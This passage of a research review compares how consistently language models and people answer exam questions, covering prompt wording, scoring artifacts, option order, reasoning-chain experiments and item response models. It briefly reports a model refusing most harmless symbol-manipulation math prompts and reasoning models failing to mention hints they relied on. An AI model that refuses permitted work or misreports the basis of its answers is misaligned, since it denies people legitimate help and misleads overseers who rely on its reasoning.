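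Chance could well be this important in practice. In the ReasonBENCH reruns, run-to-run variability made up about 28% of the variance with no change in wording, about the same as the share in *Brittlebench* for the two commercial models. However, the tests and settings were different, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero in *Brittlebench*, so its answers may have been steadier there.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) directly compares the effects of rerunning a model and rewording its input, though on a different task: translating written mathematical proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Three models translated each text eight times. With one of the models, two translations of the same text differed in whether they were fully correct 18.4% of the time. Rewriting the proof in another style raised the rate of disagreement by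 only 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points across the models and tests. If the models had translated each version only once, nearly all of the disagreement would have looked like an effect of style.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separated the two sources on MMLU by testing three models on 200 questions, with four wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight runs. The models' average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance.

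This 2.7% isn't comparable with the figures from *Brittlebench*, because it is a share of the variance of the average score. With N items and V wordings, the relevant parts of that variance are:

items / N + wording / V + (items × wording) / (N × V)

The second term covers a wording that makes all the questions easier or harder together. The third covers a wording that helps on some questions and hurts on others, and with 200 questions and four wordings it is divided by 800. These mixed effects therefore nearly vanish from the average, even if many individual answers change. Messing's result shows that sensible changes to the instructions barely affect a model's total score, but it does not show how stable the individual answers are.

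### Right answers that the scoring missed

Some of the apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A common method, log-likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities of the answer options as the next piece of text, without having the model write a reply. If the model would have begun with "The correct answer is B", every letter has a low probability as the first word, and comparing them may mean little. Other programs search the output for a fixed phrase such as "Answer: B" and mark a correct reply of "I'd go with B" as wrong. In both cases, a new instruction can change the score by changing the form of the reply.

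Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the replies and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (They also report a range of 17 points for the second method, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation. It is probably a slip for 1.7.)

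The ranking of four open models also became steadier across different instructions, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the scoring program already recognised equivalent forms of an answer, the two methods gave similar results.

Messing had the same problem with a fifth version of the instructions, which left out the request to answer with a letter. Many replies ran too long and got cut off. Messing excluded that version, but counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

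The scoring in *Brittlebench* also seems to have missed answers, because the program accepted only a letter inside a special tag. When the prompt included solved examples and the question had quotation marks around it, Llama 3.1-8B averaged 10.7%, about half of what random guessing would give on questions with four or five options. Many of its replies must have contained no answer that the program could read. Those replies failed to follow instructions, but they aren't evidence that quotation marks disrupt reasoning.

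Better scoring doesn't remove all the sensitivity to wording. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions from each of six tests. On ARC-Challenge, the model was either right under all 12 versions of the instructions or wrong under all 12 for 86% of the questions. On the much harder GPQA, this was true of only 52%.

These results can be put on the same scale as those from *Brittlebench*. Hua and colleagues report an agreement coefficient, Fleiss' kappa, for each test. With 12 versions, the share of the variance that lies within items is (1 − kappa) × 11/12. This share is about 30% for GPQA, where kappa is 0.67, and 22% for ARC-Challenge, where kappa is 0.77. For the other four tests it is between 19% and 25%. All six shares are well below one half, but far from negligible.

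In Hua and colleagues' experiment, changing the instructions had little effect on the average score because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. Their conclusion that instructions have little effect on whether answers are correct therefore holds for the average but not for single questions. The experiment changed only the instructions and answer format, not the questions, and used models from 2024 and early 2025.

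### The order of the options

Models can also give a different answer when the options are in a different order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. The model chose A when "heat" was option A, and still chose A when "heat" moved to B, C or D and A was wrong.

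The probabilities were close. In the three new orders, the model gave "heat" 44%, 44% and 32%, while the option at A got 56%, 56% and 68%. The model had some tendency to choose the correct answer, but its bias toward A was stronger. With greedy decoding, it would give the same wrong answers every time, so rerunning the question in one order would never reveal this bias.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) reviews earlier work on how the order of answer options affects models. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered the options, and suspected that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices. Another group traced much of the effect to the letters labeling the options. In July 2026, Tamba tested four commercial models on every order of the options and could detect a preference for certain positions only where accuracy was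 between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models were rarely unsure enough for position to matter.

The most relevant evidence for standardised tests comes from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026). The researchers gave eight models 1,037 real LSAT questions, once with the answer options in their original order and once with them shuffled. Shuffling did not clearly change any model's accuracy. For GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in every section, the researchers ruled out a difference of more than 2 points.

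Individual answers were less stable, especially in small models. The leading models changed their answers on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions, and the small ones on 25% to 30%. About as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, which the researchers take as a sign of randomness rather than an effect of position.

Symmetry alone is weak evidence for this, because a model that always favored A would also gain on some questions and lose on others as shuffling moved correct answers to and from A. Better evidence is that the models chose the five letters about equally often. But only reruns in the original order could show how many of the changes were due to shuffling. If a small model had a 50% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and gave consistent results on the rest, about a quarter of its results would differ between two runs even with the options in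 the same order.

### New names and numbers

A more drastic change keeps the structure of a problem but replaces its details. This goes beyond a strict change of wording, because new numbers usually change the answer. But a respondent who understands the method should be able to apply it to any small numbers.

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle that most adults can solve. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They made four versions with different values of N and M, none above 7, and ran each at least 30 times.

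GPT-4 averaged 48%, but it was nearly always right on one version of the question and nearly always wrong on another. It had 60 attempts at each version, so the standard error for each was at most 6.5 percentage points. With this many attempts, the change in the question clearly caused the change in the results, whereas the single runs in *Brittlebench* leave room for doubt.

To test whether the models had trouble with the numbers or the family relationships, the researchers kept the first sentence and asked simpler questions, such as how many siblings Alice has. Most of the differences between versions disappeared. The models could therefore do the individual steps but didn't reliably combine them.

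On the versions that a model usually got wrong, its answers clustered on particular wrong numbers, so majority voting over repeated runs would not have helped. Such a model would seem consistently right or consistently wrong to a user who asked only one version, depending on the version.

Models that reason at length before answering did better, though many still varied. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on a similar puzzle about friends, with large differences between versions of the puzzle, even though it scored 97% on a much harder set of mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview varied little and averaged above 70%.

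Familiarity with a puzzle can hide the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the Alice puzzle, solved nearly all versions of it but did badly on an unpublished puzzle with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the Alice puzzle had leaked into the model's training data. When they trained a small Llama model on the Alice puzzle, it improved on that puzzle but not on the one with Alice and Bob.

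These results come from older models and a handful of puzzles. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) is a larger test that turns 100 school mathematics problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers. Nezhurina and colleagues point out that even in 2024, strong models' accuracy did not collapse on it. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 of these problems in original and modified form. The model's accuracy was 1.3 points lower on the modified versions, and it solved the original but failed the modified version for only 1.8% of the problems.

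Some of the remaining variation may come from real differences in difficulty. For example, 20 + 30 is easier than 27 + 38, although both fit the same template. *LPDS* (2026) describes an automatic search for harder versions of problems that keep the same logic. All the models tested made more errors on the versions it found than on randomly chosen ones. Such differences in difficulty matter less for the Alice puzzle, where the only calculation is adding 1 to a small number.

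Newer models also handle hard-to-read text much better. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranges the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while two smaller open models lost about half their accuracy. Gemini's accuracy still depended on the layout. It was 99% when the text ran back and forth across the page in a snake pattern, but 65% when the same pattern ran up and down.

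Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, largely because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Refusals count as wrong answers, so the drop is a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability.

Even the newest models are not fully stable, as the stricter score on Humanity's First Exam showed.

### The same changes with people

Researchers rarely check whether people react to these changes in the same way as language models. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) did so for text classification. People and five open models judged how offensive a comment was, or which emotion a text expressed. For each task, both groups received the same standard instructions and the same nine altered versions.

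The researchers collected 100 answers per text from each model and ten from people, then measured how far the distribution of answers moved from the one under the standard instructions. The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical. It averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but this doesn't mean that people were more sensitive, because two groups of ten people will give somewhat different answers even with the same instructions.

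For people, the divergence was about the same for every alteration, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across alterations, compared with 0.14 for models. In the offensiveness task, a trivial change of conjunction gave a divergence of 0.31 for people, and reversing the order of the labels gave 0.32. For the model Mixtral-8x7B, the figures were 0.10 and 0.48.

People did react to some changes. In the offensiveness task, two new sets of labels, added definitions, a request to state one's confidence and the reversed label order all had statistically significant effects, although the divergence for the reversed order was small. In the emotion task, synonyms of the labels, a typo in a label and an instruction to be careful had significant effects. New labels and answer formats affected both people and models. Typos and label order affected people less, but sometimes still changed their answers.

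The human results are uncertain because different people saw each version, so a few unusually strict raters in one group could create a difference that looks like an effect of the instructions. Each person also rated 20 texts, but the tests treated the ratings as independent, which makes chance differences look more significant. With 18 tests at the 5% level, about one should be significant even if nothing had any effect.

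It is also unclear how far the findings apply to exams. Whether a comment is offensive is partly a matter of opinion, so a person may reasonably move from "very" to "somewhat" when the scale changes. But a question about the speed of a train has one right answer, and someone who knows how to find it has less reason to be swayed by the format.

People taking exams slightly prefer the middle options. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003), in *Guess Where*, found that about 55% of the wrong answers people chose on a typical four-option test were in the two middle positions, compared with the 50% expected from an even spread. Questions with the correct answer in the middle are therefore slightly easier. As with models, this should matter mainly when the test-taker is unsure, because a student who knows the answer will choose it in any position.

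People can be much more sensitive to the content of a question. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short problems about everyday situations. In one, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to decide whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. Most people (79%) correctly chose "colder", but fewer than 1% did when the researchers replaced the coffee with stew.

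The stove can't heat either of them from across the room, so in principle the noun shouldn't matter. But a result below 1% is far too low to come from guessing. Readers probably assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, and so answered a slightly different question from the one asked. This is more like the salmon argument, in which knowledge of the world interferes with the logic, than like a typo or a reordered list.

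Models made many of the same mistakes as people. The researchers grouped the main set of problems into 22 categories by topic and form of question. Across these categories, the results of Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy. Both did better on problems about north and south when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a painting. On pairs like the coffee and the stew, where only the noun changed, the correlation was 0.40.

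In a second group of 70 people who saw some problems twice, a person who got a problem wrong the first time had 3.8 times the odds of getting it wrong again. People's mistakes therefore weren't just lapses of attention. The content of the question caused errors that partly persisted, as the numbers in the Alice puzzle did for GPT-4.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely on matching a situation to familiar patterns. The behavioral results fit this explanation, but people and models could also be using different processes in which the same everyday associations cause errors. For models, the researchers could test the idea directly by switching off parts of the network. The models' answers became less like people's when the researchers switched off the parts that responded to specific content, such as "painting" or "mountain", and the effect was much larger than when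 they switched off the parts that responded to abstract relations, such as "north of".

The strongest models avoided many of these errors, so they resembled people less. People averaged 71% on the main set of problems, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1.

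## Tracing how answers are reached: human strategies and model reasoning chains

A student who picks B one day and D the next may have misread the question, used a different method or guessed between the last two options. The answers alone don't show which of these happened or where in the solution the change began, so researchers also record how people and models reach their answers. With people, they track eye movements or ask the test-taker to think aloud. With language models, they can read the reasoning chain, stop it at any sentence and have the model continue from that point many times.

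### Building an answer or ruling options out

Much of the research on human strategies uses matrix tests. Each item shows a grid of nine cells, eight of which contain geometric figures that follow hidden rules. The test-taker chooses the figure for the empty cell from several options, often eight. These tests require almost no vocabulary or school mathematics, so strategy is easier to separate from background knowledge than on the SAT or GRE.

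Suppose that in every row of a grid, the third cell combines the shapes in the first two, and the lines get thicker from the top row to the bottom. The last row has a thick circle, a thick cross and an empty cell.

In *constructive matching*, the test-taker studies the rows, works out both rules and pictures the answer, a thick circle with a thick cross, before looking for it among the options. In *response elimination*, the test-taker compares each option with the grid, rules out those that don't fit and chooses the one that remains. Option A is only a circle, so it has too few shapes. Option B has thin lines, unlike the rest of the bottom row. Some people mix the two strategies by finding one rule, crossing out every option that breaks it, and then looking for the next rule.

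A partial solution can make answers unstable. If four of the eight options have thick lines, someone who finds only the rule about thickness has to guess among those four, with a 25% chance of being right, and may well choose differently on a retest. Someone who finds both rules has one option left and should choose it again.

There is broad evidence that people who use constructive matching score higher, according to *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions*. In one of the newest studies, von Gugelberg (2026), in *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*, recorded the eye movements of 300 people during a matrix test of up to 30 minutes. The study used three measures:

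- how often a person's gaze switched between the grid and the options, relative to the time spent on the item
- the share of the time that the person spent looking at the grid
- how much of the time had passed before the person first looked at the options

Constructive matching should produce few switches, a lot of time on the grid and a late first look at the options. High scorers showed this pattern on all three measures. *The Development of Relational Reasoning* reports a similar link between constructive matching and higher scores in both children and adults, and the strategy became more common as children got older.

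This doesn't prove that the strategy causes the high scores. Someone who sees the rules at once doesn't need to look at the options, so ability may determine the strategy.

### Changing strategy during a test

About fifty years ago, the psychologist Richard Snow noticed that some people used one approach for a whole matrix test, while others changed when their first approach failed. In some later studies, people fell back on elimination on harder items, perhaps because they could no longer hold all the rules in mind, while in others they used constructive matching more.

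Ability may explain part of the disagreement. In von Gugelberg's experiment, people switched their gaze less often and spent a larger share of their time on the grid when items were harder, and both changes were greater among high scorers. *The Development of Relational Reasoning* also found that people who did more constructive matching on the harder problems scored higher overall.

Most matrix tests put the easy items first, which makes it hard to separate the effect of difficulty from that of having already worked for 20 minutes. The test in von Gugelberg's study mixed easy and hard items. As the test went on, people spent a smaller share of their time on the grid but waited longer before first looking at the options, so the group didn't move clearly towards either strategy. Individuals differed more in how their behavior changed over the test than in how they responded to harder items.

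One possible reason is learning, since some people may realise after a few items that the same kinds of rules keep coming back, and start looking for them. This supports Tang and colleagues' claim that students adapt their strategy during a session. It also means two people who begin a test with the same ability can differ by the end.

### Guessing and rechecking

People who give up on an item still have to choose an option, so if they lose effort during a test, their answers should become faster and less accurate. People in von Gugelberg's study answered slightly faster towards the end, but their accuracy didn't fall, so they probably weren't guessing more as the test went on. They could still have guessed at a steady rate throughout. Von Gugelberg suggests that future studies include an "I don't know" option, which would help to measure this.

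Rechecking is also hard to identify from eye movements, because comparing a chosen option with the grid again produces more gaze switches, just as eliminating options does. On hard items late in the test, people switched their gaze less often, so rechecking probably doesn't explain why they spent longer on the grid. The experiment didn't count rechecks directly, and Tang and colleagues didn't measure them in their five students either.

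Rechecking makes answers more stable if the person catches a slip, such as a misread minus sign. But a person undecided between two options may switch back and forth, and the final answer then depends on when time runs out.

### The sentence that decides a model's answer

Everything a model writes depends on the text before it, so an early choice of method can settle the result. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut reasoning chains off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer stopped changing after some point, it was probably settled by then. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) substituted other likely tokens at each point in a text and let the model continue. The likely final answer sometimes changed abruptly at a single token.

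In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of whole sentences. They used a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one reasoning chain that reached the right answer and one that didn't. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

For every sentence, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, then compared the final answers. When the model restarts from before a sentence, it often writes nearly the same sentence again, which would hide the sentence's effect, so the researchers counted only the restarts in which the new sentence had a different meaning.

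When the researchers restarted the reasoning chain, sentences that set out a plan or questioned earlier work changed the final answer most, while calculations and recalled facts mattered less. Calculations had the largest effect when the researchers instead interrupted the chain and demanded an immediate answer. These results are compatible because the calculation supplies the number, but once the model has a plan, it usually does the same calculation after every restart.

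One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model began working toward 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 becomes 0110 and its initial zero is dropped. The multiplication is correct, so the model can catch the error only by reconsidering its plan to count four binary digits for every base-16 digit.

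The law of total variance shows how much of a model's run-to-run variability can come from one choice. Suppose a model starts half its runs on a problem with a plan that succeeds 90% of the time, and the other half with a plan that succeeds 10% of the time. The variance between the plans is 0.4² = 0.16, and the variance within each plan is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total is 0.25, so the choice of plan accounts for 64% of the variance.

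Sentences can have such large effects only when the result is uncertain to begin with, and Bogdan and colleagues picked their ten problems for that reason. Sentences would matter much less on items that a model nearly always gets right.

### When a wrong step spoils the answer

Researchers can also plant an error and see whether the model recovers. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two small reasoning models the correct solution to a competition problem as their first step, after removing the sentences that stated the answer. One model then answered correctly 94.8% of the time and the other 71.4%. When the researchers changed the value of the answer in the remaining text by 1 or 10, the first model's accuracy fell to 28.5% and the second's to 37.0%.

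Altering a reasoning chain probably has a larger effect than an ordinary slip would, because the altered text contains a specific wrong result that the model can copy. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model followed a wrong answer placed in the last step of a chain 59% of the time. On commonsense questions, altering the last step, which contained the answer, had an effect 54 percentage points larger than altering the step before it.

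Liao and colleagues also looked at first steps that a model had written itself. If the first step led to a wrong answer, the final answer was on average 40 percentage points less likely to be right. Hard questions could cause errors at both stages, but a gap of 33 to 43 points remained when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty.

An error does much less damage when the question is easy for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with 7,691 chains in which Google's small model Gemma-2-9B had reached the right answer. They altered one step about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

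| Test | Model's normal accuracy | Wrong answers after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (many school and professional subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics problems had altered numbers or operations, while the other tests had altered arguments, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the pattern held when Jia and Mu used the same kinds of alteration on different tests. Within MMLU, wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

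Some of these failures would probably have happened without the planted error, since a model that averages 58% on a test can easily get an item right once and wrong the next time. However, words from the error reappeared more often in the continuations that went wrong, so it must have contributed to at least some of them. Fragile intermediate reasoning, as Tang and colleagues call it, therefore seems to be a problem mainly on questions near the limit of a model's ability.

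### Why errors don't simply multiply

A short calculation suggests that long chains should usually fail. Suppose a solution has n steps, each step has a probability p of being right, and a single error ruins the answer. If the errors are independent:

chance of a right answer = pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would solve a 20-step problem about 67% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to about 36%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts AI researcher Yann LeCun's 2023 argument that errors compound in the same way with every token a model writes.

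Both assumptions are doubtful. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier steps. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth step, so one error can make the next more likely. Using a larger model didn't solve this, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate however many mistakes the record contained.

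Models can also recover. Suppose that after an error, each later step gives the model a 20% chance of getting back on track. The chance of being on track after 20 steps then rises considerably:

| Chance that a step is right | No recovery | 20% chance of recovery at each later step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 91% |
| 95% | 36% | 80% |

The 20% figure is invented, but it shows how strongly the result depends on self-correction. The chance of success keeps falling as the chain gets longer unless errors can be corrected, in which case it levels off.

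The simple model fits long procedures best when every step matters. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy still falls quickly on such tasks, even when each step is easy. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) gives a counterexample: a computation of 196 dependent steps that produces a digital fingerprint of a file. Under the simple model, a language model with 98% accuracy per step would complete it without an error only 2% of the time.

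The researchers made the arithmetic more reliable by repeating individual operations and comparing the results. Taking a majority vote over three independent attempts at each step would raise a model's accuracy per step from 98% to 99.88%, and it would get all 196 steps right 79% of the time. Voting only on the final answer would help little, since nearly every complete run would contain an error.

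An exam question has far fewer steps, and many tokens in its solution hardly matter, so multiplying per-token error rates is especially misleading.

### Randomness in long reasoning

Long chains contain more points at which two runs can separate, so their errors might be more random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 at least 30 times on most questions. They split each model's error into two parts:

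error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the model's typical answer and the correct one. The variance measures how much the answers from individual runs differ from the typical answer. *Error-incoherence* is the variance as a share of the total error. It is zero if a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

The longer the models reasoned about a question, the larger the random share of their errors, both on multiple-choice science questions and on programming tasks. But the models also reasoned longer on harder questions, so the researchers split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more random.

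Long reasoning chains may accompany random errors without causing them. A model that starts with an unpromising approach may write more because it keeps trying alternatives, just as a student who fills three pages on a short problem is often stuck. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the models' errors became somewhat less random. If length itself caused the randomness, the errors should have become more random.

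On the multiple-choice tests, each run's prompt had different example questions, so some of the measured variance may come from the examples rather than from run-to-run variability.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out a more serious problem. When each run gives a single option and the most common answer is correct, the bias is practically zero, so the method counts all the error as random. A model that is right on eight runs out of nine therefore gets the maximum error-incoherence of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer on eight runs out of nine gets only 0.125.

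Suppose a model chooses the right option in 60% of its runs and the same distractor in the other 40%. By this measure its errors are entirely random, although it makes the same mistake every time it fails. The measure shows whether errors outweigh the correct answer, but not how they are spread over the wrong options.

Comparisons between questions are difficult to interpret because the most common answer is more often right on easy questions. This is less likely to explain the difference between longer and shorter runs on the same question, since their accuracy was similar. The evidence that longer runs have more random errors is therefore reasonably good, but the evidence that extra reasoning causes those errors is weak.

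### The middle step of an exam question

Tang and colleagues looked for the step at which models go wrong on real exam questions. They divided each solution into three steps and scored each one separately. For a word problem, the steps are identifying the type of problem, writing an equation and calculating the result.

Models were up to 97% accurate at the start, but at the middle step they scored only 49% to 56% when writing equations and 51% to 65% when reading data from tables and charts. In one GRE problem, the task is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd integers that add up to 111. Claude wrote x + (x + 1) + (x + 2) = 111, which describes any consecutive integers. Consecutive odd numbers are two apart, so the equation should have been x + (x + 2) + (x + 4) = 111, which gives 35.

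When the models judged distractors, their accuracy fell at the middle step and recovered at the last, a pattern Tang and colleagues call V-shaped. But when the models solved the questions themselves, their accuracy at the last step was still 20 to 30 points lower than at the first.

The scores for different steps aren't directly comparable because each kind of step had its own scoring rule. At the start, the model often only had to name the right category, such as "probability". An equation had to be mathematically equivalent to the correct one. In reading questions, the score measured how closely the model's selected sentences overlapped with the correct evidence. A model that selected a five-sentence paragraph containing the one relevant sentence would score 20%. Some of the drop in scores at the middle step may therefore reflect stricter scoring.

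A prompt that made the models write out and check each equation before calculating provides better evidence that equations are a weak point. With it, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 31.1% to 53.6% on GMAT problem solving and from 33.9% to 62.1% on GRE numeric entry. The prompt also made the models work more methodically, so checking may not explain the whole improvement.

### Self-checking in people and models

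Claude's wrong equation gives 36 as the smallest number. Checking the sum wouldn't reveal the mistake, since 36, 37 and 38 add up to 111, but rereading the question would, since the answer has to be odd. Tang and colleagues say that students make such checks and that models more often continue without correcting themselves.

Reasoning models write many checks, but most don't appear in the solution a user sees, so someone who read only the solutions would think the models rarely checked anything. According to *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), evaluation makes up 18.8% of the steps in models' internal reasoning but only 5.4% of the steps in their final solutions.

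These checks can affect the result. Sentences that expressed doubt or returned to an earlier step were among those that most changed the final answer in Bogdan and colleagues' restarts. Jia and Mu found that a model trained specifically for reasoning was less likely than Gemma to follow a planted error.

Recovery from an early error is still unreliable. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 7,930 tokens after a correct opening step and 8,087 after an altered one, a difference of 2%. If the model had usually noticed the error, it would probably have written much more to correct it.

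It is also hard to tell whether a model that recovers from an error has detected it. Jia and Mu had another model judge whether continuations that reached the right answer had corrected the planted error or ignored it. The judge classified 4% of them as ignoring the error under one set of instructions and 89% under another. Two people who labelled a sample agreed much better with each other, and they often labelled an error as ignored when the judge had labelled it as corrected.

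The largest direct comparison with people comes from Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud on 30 problems and one reasoning chain per problem from each of 15 open models. The problems ranged from story problems with a clear answer to case analyses with several defensible ones. Another model, GPT-4.1, then labelled both sets for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step, setting a goal or assessing one's own knowledge.

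Models used nearly all the elements of reasoning that people used, including those for monitoring their own work, but in different situations. When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning tended to become incoherent, and they commented more on what they did and didn't know. Models' wrong solutions stayed highly coherent. On the open-ended problems, models also monitored themselves less than people did.

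Part of this difference may come from comparing speech with writing. People who think aloud hesitate and leave sentences unfinished, while models learn from a lot of polished text. But the finding still matters to anyone who reads a model's solution to decide whether to trust it, because a wrong solution may look as orderly as a right one.

Tang and colleagues' claim is therefore too simple about models, and it may be too generous to people. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) summarises earlier research in which beginners did little spontaneous monitoring and rarely adjusted their strategy, while experts were more explicit about what they were doing. A student who has barely learned algebra may not know what to check, whereas a strong GMAT candidate may check every answer.

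Borchers and colleagues also tested whether a model could imitate students. They used 630 remarks by ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems, and asked GPT-4.1 to continue as a beginner would. The model's remarks were longer and less varied than the students', and followed more smoothly from what came before. For example, when a student said only "Two atoms", the model wrote out a full solution with a formula.

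GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of the steps right, but the model's average prediction was 69% when it was given only the student's previous remark, and 83% when it was also given the problem and the tutor's feedback. Its predictions were fairly consistent between runs, with a correlation of about 0.77. Simulated students like these would therefore be a poor substitute for real ones in a study of human variability.

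### Time spent on an answer

Tang and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test to compare how long models took to reach right and wrong answers on the SAT and TOEFL. The test ranks all the times and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They found no significant difference for any model or prompting method.

Generation time is a crude measure of reasoning, because it also depends on how busy the provider's computers are. The listed settings also capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, about half the average length of the chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied. That cap would hide many differences between short and long solutions.

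Hägele and colleagues measured reasoning length in tokens and found that models reasoned longer about harder questions. Human solving time also tends to increase with difficulty, and several studies that von Gugelberg reviews found that this increase was greater in people with higher reasoning ability.

For a single question, however, the length of a solution is a weak indicator of whether the answer is right. Hägele and colleagues found that longer and shorter runs on the same question were about equally accurate. A model can write a long solution, and a student can work slowly, either because they are checking carefully or because they are pursuing an approach that doesn't work.

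### What the records can leave out

A test-taker's commentary and a model's reasoning chain are both incomplete evidence of how the answer came about. People can't describe every association that makes an option seem right, and talking while solving a problem may change how they solve it. If they describe the solution afterwards, they may reconstruct a tidier process than the one they went through.

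Researchers long doubted the validity of think-aloud reports, and most studies were small because transcription was so laborious. Automatic transcription has made larger studies practical. For example, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24 in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. There is also some evidence that the reports contain real information about how people reach their answers. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026), statistical models of people's choices made better predictions when researchers built them from both the choices and think-aloud records than from the choices alone.

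Eye movements don't depend on what people can put into words, but they need interpretation too. Two people can look at a grid for the same 30 seconds while one works out a rule and the other thinks about something unrelated.

A model's chain can omit the real reason for an answer. In an experiment that Jia and Mu cite, reasoning models that had used a hint in the prompt mentioned it less than 20% of the time. In Jia and Mu's own results on school mathematics, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer after a planted error but explicitly corrected the error in only 1.6% of cases. The written steps can't have fully determined those answers, so a mistake in the chain isn't necessarily what caused a wrong answer. Restarting the model from before and after the mistake is a much better test.

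## Which items are hard: statistical models fitted to people and to language models

People and language models both make more errors on some questions than on others. If they fail on the same questions, the same features may be causing the errors, but if not, they could have very different abilities even when their scores are equal. To compare the two groups, researchers need a measure of each question's difficulty that doesn't depend on who took the test.

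### The Rasch model

An item that 60% of a class gets right could be an easy item in a weak class or a hard one in a strong class. The simplest item response model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed, separates these cases by giving every respondent an ability, θ, and every item a difficulty, b:

chance of a right answer = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

A student with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance for an item of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance for an item of difficulty 2. The chance depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. As a result, two respondents who answer the same items and get the same number right get the same ability estimate, even if they got different items right.

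The Rasch model ignores guessing, so many exams use a version with three parameters per item:

chance of a right answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance that someone whose ability is far below the item's difficulty still answers correctly, which is about 0.25 with four options. The parameter a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak respondents. If a is 1 and c is 0.25, a student whose ability is 1 above the item's difficulty has an 80% chance of answering correctly, compared with 73% if c were 0.

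### How predictable the answers are

Once a researcher has estimated abilities and difficulties, *fit statistics* show whether the actual answers vary as much as the model expects. The most common one is the *infit*:

infit = sum of (result − p)² / sum of p(1 − p)

The result is 1 or 0, p is the predicted chance of a right answer, and the sums run over everyone who answered the item. The expected value is about 1. A value well below 1 means the answers are more predictable than the model implies, and a value well above 1 means they are more erratic.

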